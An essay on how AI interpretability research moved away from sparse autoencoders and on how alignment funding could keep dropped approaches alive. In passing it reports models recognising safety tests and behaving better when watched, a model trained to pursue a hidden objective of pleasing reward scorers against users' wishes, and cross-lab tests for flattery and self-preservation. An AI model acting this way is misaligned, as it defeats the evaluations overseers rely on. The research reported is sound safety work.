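A neural network processes text or images as long lists of numbers called activations, which are the outputs of simple units called neurons. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

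A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unfold them. It learns a long list of patterns, or features, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation *x* as a sum

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

in which almost all the strengths *f* are zero. In a simple version, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the sum easier to read but the reconstruction worse. If the reconstruction error were zero and every feature made sense to a person, researchers could describe the whole activation in terms they understood.

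Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on this technique. In hindsight they think they made slow progress because they measured the wrong thing. They found designs that reduced the reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how useful a reduction was when some error remained. They learned more when they tested the technique on specific tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from a few understandable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove specific knowledge from models also went poorly.

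In March 2025 the team published its negative results and gave the technique lower priority. It acknowledged that sparse autoencoders had helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as signals inside a model that distinguish people and places it can recall facts about from those it can't. But the team thought this was too little to justify the effort the field was putting in.

Their December 2025 post went further and gave up the aim of complete reverse-engineering. One of its main examples came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts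 was the best way to find that direction, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

A year later Anthropic made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team had long aimed mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gives several reasons that have little to do with failed experiments. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also needed to investigate real incidents of bad behaviour, including the break-ins.

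Part of the effort has moved to tools that translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the description must contain. The descriptions helped Anthropic's auditors detect that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating some situations as tests without saying so. But they can describe things that the activation doesn't contain, and Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

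### Abandonment, good judgment or neither

Both laboratories seem to have responded sensibly. DeepMind's researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders themselves, had good reason to hope they would succeed, and compared them with simpler methods on several tasks. They kept using the technique where it worked. Unlucky trials are unlikely to explain disappointing results on such different tasks, and Anthropic also had other reasons for its change.

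However, the tests measured whether the technique was useful now, which is weak evidence about whether a full explanation is possible. Nanda and colleagues concede that they "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment". *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that work on a model's internals takes extra effort, yet under Nanda and colleagues' approach it has to compete with easier methods on practical tasks. It argues that the research that survives is whatever wins on those tasks, whether or not it produces understanding. One commenter on DeepMind's post worried that the next generation of researchers might give up on a deep understanding of intelligence "before they even know what they've given up on". Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which can greatly reduce the risk from AI.

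The failure of one technique should count less against the larger aim when there are more other routes to it. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.5 that a full explanation is achievable. If she thinks sparse autoencoders are nearly the only route, she might expect them to do well with probability 0.9 if the aim is achievable and 0.1 if it isn't. Their failure then multiplies her odds by 0.1/0.9, and her credence falls to 0.1. If she sees several other routes, her probability that sparse autoencoders do well if the aim is achievable might be only 0.4. Their failure then multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.9, and her credence falls only to 0.4.

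Several groups have tried other approaches since DeepMind's negative results. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI paper that Gao announced on the forum, trained models in which most of the connections are zero, so each neuron has only a few to trace. For simple tasks, they isolated small circuits that people can understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls this "a very ambitious bet". The Alignment Research Center was still working on its tiny networks in January 2026. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, holds in *On optimism for interpretability* that people can build the most advanced AI systems in ways they understand.

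People are still producing evidence about the goal, so this was not abandonment in Zollman's sense. The two laboratories moved their effort based on good evidence about one technique and much weaker evidence about the goal behind it. Their decisions also don't count as two independent verdicts, because Lindsey and several of his Anthropic colleagues commented on drafts of DeepMind's post a year before his team announced its change. An early verdict could spread through that sort of contact, although Lindsey's stated reasons give no sign that he was simply following DeepMind.

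### The neurons that researchers stopped reading

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers in the same field studied neurons directly. Their decision to stop looks more like the trap. In a 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the field, himself included, stopped because it misread its early evidence.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They published it as an example of superposition. It was the only such example they showed, and Cammarata writes that he never saw another. He now thinks it was ordinary generalisation. At the time, almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer made sense, but 99–100% of them did when he retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design and the same size and training data.

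His figures for language models have changed as much. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a modern model, Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that neurons have jobs that people can describe concisely and predict.

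If this is right, a widely read result led much of the field to drop a good approach for several years. It would also help explain why sparse autoencoders disappointed, since they were meant to solve a problem that mostly did not exist.

The evidence still comes from one company. Cammarata, who also co-wrote the companion paper, calls his essay a working hypothesis. His percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses he includes.

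Even if he is right, chance played a small part. By his account, the early researchers had weak tools and a badly designed network to study, so another hundred neurons examined in the same way would have looked just as confusing. Palmer's stain misled ulcer researchers in a similar way. The return to neurons doesn't fit Zollman's model well either, because the model doesn't include help from outside. People who were not studying neurons had improved the design of networks for other reasons, which happened to make the neurons easier to read.

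A sparser network might still have helped if some group had never seen the 2019 example and had kept studying neurons. But that group might also have spent those years using the same weak tools and found nothing.

### What forum members have made of the effect

Members of these forums and of neighbouring communities have discussed the Zollman effect by name. One compared a community in which everyone reads everything to wind-pollinated palm trees on an island with two kinds of soil. As long as all the trees exchange pollen, none can adapt fully to either soil. Similarly, people who try to keep up with every new topic and piece of jargon have less time to become good at one thing. Zollman's model leaves out this drawback of communication, which would exist even if every result were correct. The writer calls such effects only "Zollman-like".

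A related proposal on the same forum would divide researchers into small, close groups with a few links between them. On this view, most groups could be wrong without much harm, as long as one found a great solution that everyone else could verify. That fits a search problem, where others can confirm that a solution works once somebody has found it. It fits alignment less well while researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, because the group that found one might not be able to convince the others.

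Other members complain that alignment researchers have too little contact with established fields, so they ignore relevant work and waste effort reinventing it. Both complaints can be true. A community can be so closely connected that all its members hear the same verdict within a week, yet have so few ties to other fields that the people who might doubt the verdict never hear it.

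## Ways to keep an unpopular approach under study

A research community can protect an unpopular approach without making its members communicate less. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, reviewed the mechanisms from the models and asked which a real community could and should use. They rejected general limits on communication and favoured having funders set aside money for less promising work, requiring companies to share their research, and supporting marginalised researchers.

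The table compares these options, along with lotteries and temporary isolation, which they also discuss.

| Option | Does it keep the rejected approach under test? | How much useful data does it withhold? | Who bears the cost? | Can it be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit communication | Sometimes, on hard problems | A lot | Everyone, through delay | With difficulty |
| Reserve some funding | Yes, while the money lasts | None | The favoured approach, and researchers who take the risk | Yes, most easily with few funders |
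| Fund by weighted lottery | Some of the time | None | The same people | Yes, if somebody applies |
| Make companies share results | Only indirectly | Less than now | Companies | Only with new laws or incentives |
| Support marginalised researchers | Where they work on different things | Less than now | Mostly funders and institutions | Yes, but slowly |
| Isolate teams for a time | Not by itself | All of it, until the teams meet | The teams, who duplicate work | Yes, within one project |

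### Why not simply talk less

Scientists want others to read their work, so reducing communication would require professional societies to hold fewer conferences, journals to publish more slowly, or funders to cut travel money. Wu and O'Connor think such limits would generally do more harm than good. They cite the delays and lasting disagreements in the models, and add that the limits would violate the norm that academic scientists share their results as widely as possible.

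Wu and O'Connor don't want to encourage stubbornness or confirmation bias, though both can help communities in the models find the better theory. These traits are hard to change, and scientists who stubbornly oppose a consensus may damage public trust in science.

### Reserved money and lotteries

A funder can put most of its money into the most promising approach and smaller amounts into others. Researchers can then keep sharing all their results. Wu and O'Connor consider this the closest practical match to the best strategies for a single gambler, who mostly plays the better machine and occasionally tries the other.

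How long a funder must support an unpopular treatment depends on how hard it is to tell that the treatment is better. Suppose a community has wrongly dropped a better treatment, and everyone's credence that it is better has fallen to 0.2. A funder pays one team to keep giving it to 1,000 patients per round. If the treatment cures 51% of patients, a typical round multiplies everyone's odds by about 2.2, so two rounds are enough for the others to return to it. If it cures 50.1%, a typical round multiplies the odds by only 1.008, and the team would need about 173 rounds.

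Long grants also suit fields with expensive equipment or lengthy training, where researchers can't change direction whenever a funder wants them to. Wu and O'Connor suggest protecting a few laboratories that stay with the unpopular approach. People in those laboratories are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it, so they may deserve extra pay or recognition. Kitcher's and Strevens's accounts suggest that having fewer rivals already offsets some of this risk, but that incentive may not attract the right number of people.

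A reserve works only if the funder can recognise an approach worth protecting. Wu and O'Connor don't think funders should preserve every disagreement. For example, they see no need for more doubters on the question of whether humans are warming the climate. In less settled fields, experts often disagree about which approaches are promising, and reviewers tend to prefer proposals that look safe and familiar.

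A funding lottery reduces the reviewers' influence. In a typical design, the funder rejects clearly inadequate proposals, perhaps accepts a few exceptional ones, and draws lots among the rest. The draw can be weighted to give popular approaches better odds while leaving unpopular ones some chance.

Suppose researchers submit four sound proposals on a rejected approach each year, and each has a one-in-ten chance in the lottery. The probability that at least one is funded is 0.34 in a given year and 0.88 over five years. The approach may still be abandoned for a time, but the lottery will usually revive it within five years. This only works if people apply, however. If everyone has lost faith in the approach, the lottery has no proposals to choose from, whereas a funder with a reserve can recruit someone to work on it.

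The first round of rejections can also reintroduce the reviewers' preferences. Wu and O'Connor cite Lee and colleagues' argument that an initial threshold may perpetuate the funding gap between Black and white applicants, because the gap already exists at that stage. Reviewers could screen out unpopular approaches in the same way.

Wu and O'Connor recommend lotteries where informed people really disagree and the community has time to spend on many options. Alignment researchers certainly disagree, but those who expect very powerful AI within a few years may not think they have the time.

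### Company results and overlooked researchers

Making companies publish can help preserve diversity, even though it adds communication. A company's good results can bring people back to an approach they have dropped, but only if the company publishes them. In Wu's models, secrecy also made everyone else less reliable.

A strict rule requiring companies to share their results might discourage them from doing the research at all. Wu and O'Connor therefore suggest letting companies keep results private for a set period, or using patents to protect their profits after they publish. In AI, where new models appear every few months, results kept private for several years would have little practical use by the time they were shared.

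Wu and O'Connor's case for supporting marginalised researchers also draws on Wu's models, in which a group that others ignored reached the truth more often than those who ignored it. If the majority paid attention to that group's results, the whole community could benefit. Wu and O'Connor cite interviews at a mostly white institution in which academics of colour said that others devalued their topics and methods. They think supporting such researchers costs little, carries little risk, and is fair in any case. This support will keep a particular rejected approach under study only if some of these researchers are working on it.

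### Separate teams testing one claim

Wu and O'Connor make an exception for temporary isolation. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio observatories, had four teams each turn its data into an image of a black hole. Each team used a different method and tried its algorithms on test data. The teams compared their images of the real black hole only after finishing them. In "many labs" studies, several groups likewise test the same hypothesis independently and then compare results.

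If each of four imaging teams has a 10% chance of producing a particular false feature, and their errors are independent, all four will produce it one time in 10,000. If three teams copy the first, all four will produce it 10% of the time. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when the teams work in isolation, though isolation does not protect against a fault in the telescope data that all four used.

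In a similar alignment study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scorers used in training would rate highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams who didn't know about this hidden objective then investigated the model separately. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

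Separate work made the three successes more informative, since no team could adopt another's answer. But the teams were all investigating the same model, and none was likely to abandon the search because another did badly. In Zollman's model, a sparse network matters because it affects which theory people work on next. A field could run many isolated tests of its favourite theory and still have nobody testing the rival. To keep the rival under study, the field would have to assign some teams to it and let them continue after bad early results.

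### How concentrated alignment funding is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates giving by 13 funders of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $409 million of the $566 million total in 2025, or 72%. Manifund expects it to give $1 billion of about $1.85 billion in 2026, or 54%. These figures are rough, list some money under two funders, and exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The fall in Coefficient Giving's share also depends partly on an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its grants in this area by November.

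Wu and O'Connor note that a field with one or a few central funders can coordinate its research more easily. A dominant funder could, by itself, create a reserve or end most work on an approach. Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that separate organisations cover blind spots better than one large one does. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars advises donors and runs a fund, and he acknowledges the conflict of interest.

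More donors don't necessarily mean more independent decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post written from Coefficient Giving's perspective, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, most of which has to pass through a tiny number of advisers. If those advisers share the same doubts about an approach, their clients won't fund it.

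The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides some of its decisions more widely, giving about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants, according to Manifund. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of liking an unpopular approach, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. But a harmful project is just as likely to find a backer if each of them has a 5% chance of misjudging it. Lewars discusses this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, and recommends a handful of large funders who compare notes. Comparing notes reduces the risk of funding something harmful, but it could also spread a mistaken verdict.

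### Money for neglected approaches

The Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in 2025, comes close to reserving money for unpopular approaches. The fund deliberately focuses its research agenda on areas its staff think the field "currently underrates". UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 funded. The winners work in fields such as economics, learning theory and cognitive science. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choices, without a lottery.

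The fund's £27 million (about $36 million) is roughly 2% of what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. The funding may also not be repeated. UK AISI announced a new round for the summer, but it says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

Smaller programmes have reserved money for particular topics. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* covered four "underexplored approaches", including neurotechnology and the security of systems with many AI agents. By November 2026, according to Manifund, the institute's only current AI offering was a different call on different topics. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on making AI systems accept correction. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

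Coefficient Giving funds a wide range of work but has not announced a fixed share for neglected approaches. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals in 21 research directions, including theory. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation says it hopes to remain willing to bet on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics".

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution for theory and rigorous experiments, which until now researchers have mostly pursued in universities and small nonprofits. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant greatly widens the field's range of work. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far and made the grant out of confidence in the team. Nobody has promised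 to continue the funding if it loses that confidence.

These programmes mostly support approaches that few people have tried, whereas Zollman's trap concerns approaches that people tried and then dropped. Reading individual neurons is an example, if Cammarata is right. None of the funders discussed here has announced a fixed share of its budget for dropped approaches.

### Whether laboratories test each other's models

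AI laboratories publish some of their negative results, as DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders, but they choose which ones. They have also begun to check each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and helping people do harm. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

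The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to an agreement on further tests of each other's AI (*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*). In September 2026, Claims Journal reported that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on safety measures (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*). The three companies also planned a joint standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between laboratories.

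Such tests can catch errors that a company's own staff miss. They reveal much less about which training methods the company tried and abandoned, and outsiders would need to know that to continue the work or avoid repeating it. A common standard could even make the laboratories more alike, if all three optimise their models for the same tests.

### What the favoured approach loses

Funding a weak approach uses money that could have gone to a stronger one. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on the most important bets.

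OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million contribution to The Alignment Project. OpenAI gave the money partly to support research that would matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as AI advances.

Whether an unpopular approach is worth funding as insurance depends on how much the favoured approach would gain from the same money. Suppose ten teams can work on two approaches, exactly one of which can succeed, and everyone thinks the favoured one is 90% likely to be right. If each team on the right approach has a 30% chance of solving the problem, putting all ten on the favoured approach gives an 87% chance of success. Moving one team to the other approach raises this to 89%, because a tenth team adds little to the first nine. But if each team has only a 3% chance, moving one team lowers the overall chance of success from 24% to 22%.

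Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, which supports the objection by suggesting that the favoured approaches could still use more researchers. But its commitments to technical safety, security and training grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. With spending growing that fast, each additional dollar for a popular approach probably achieves less.

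The calculation also leaves out what the tenth team learns. If the team gets good results, others can join it the following year, and if it doesn't, the field can be more confident in the approach it favours. Wu and O'Connor add that even an approach that really is worse may lead to something better. A drug that does worse than its rival in every trial may be very effective in combination with a third drug, and doctors who had stopped studying it would be unlikely to find out.
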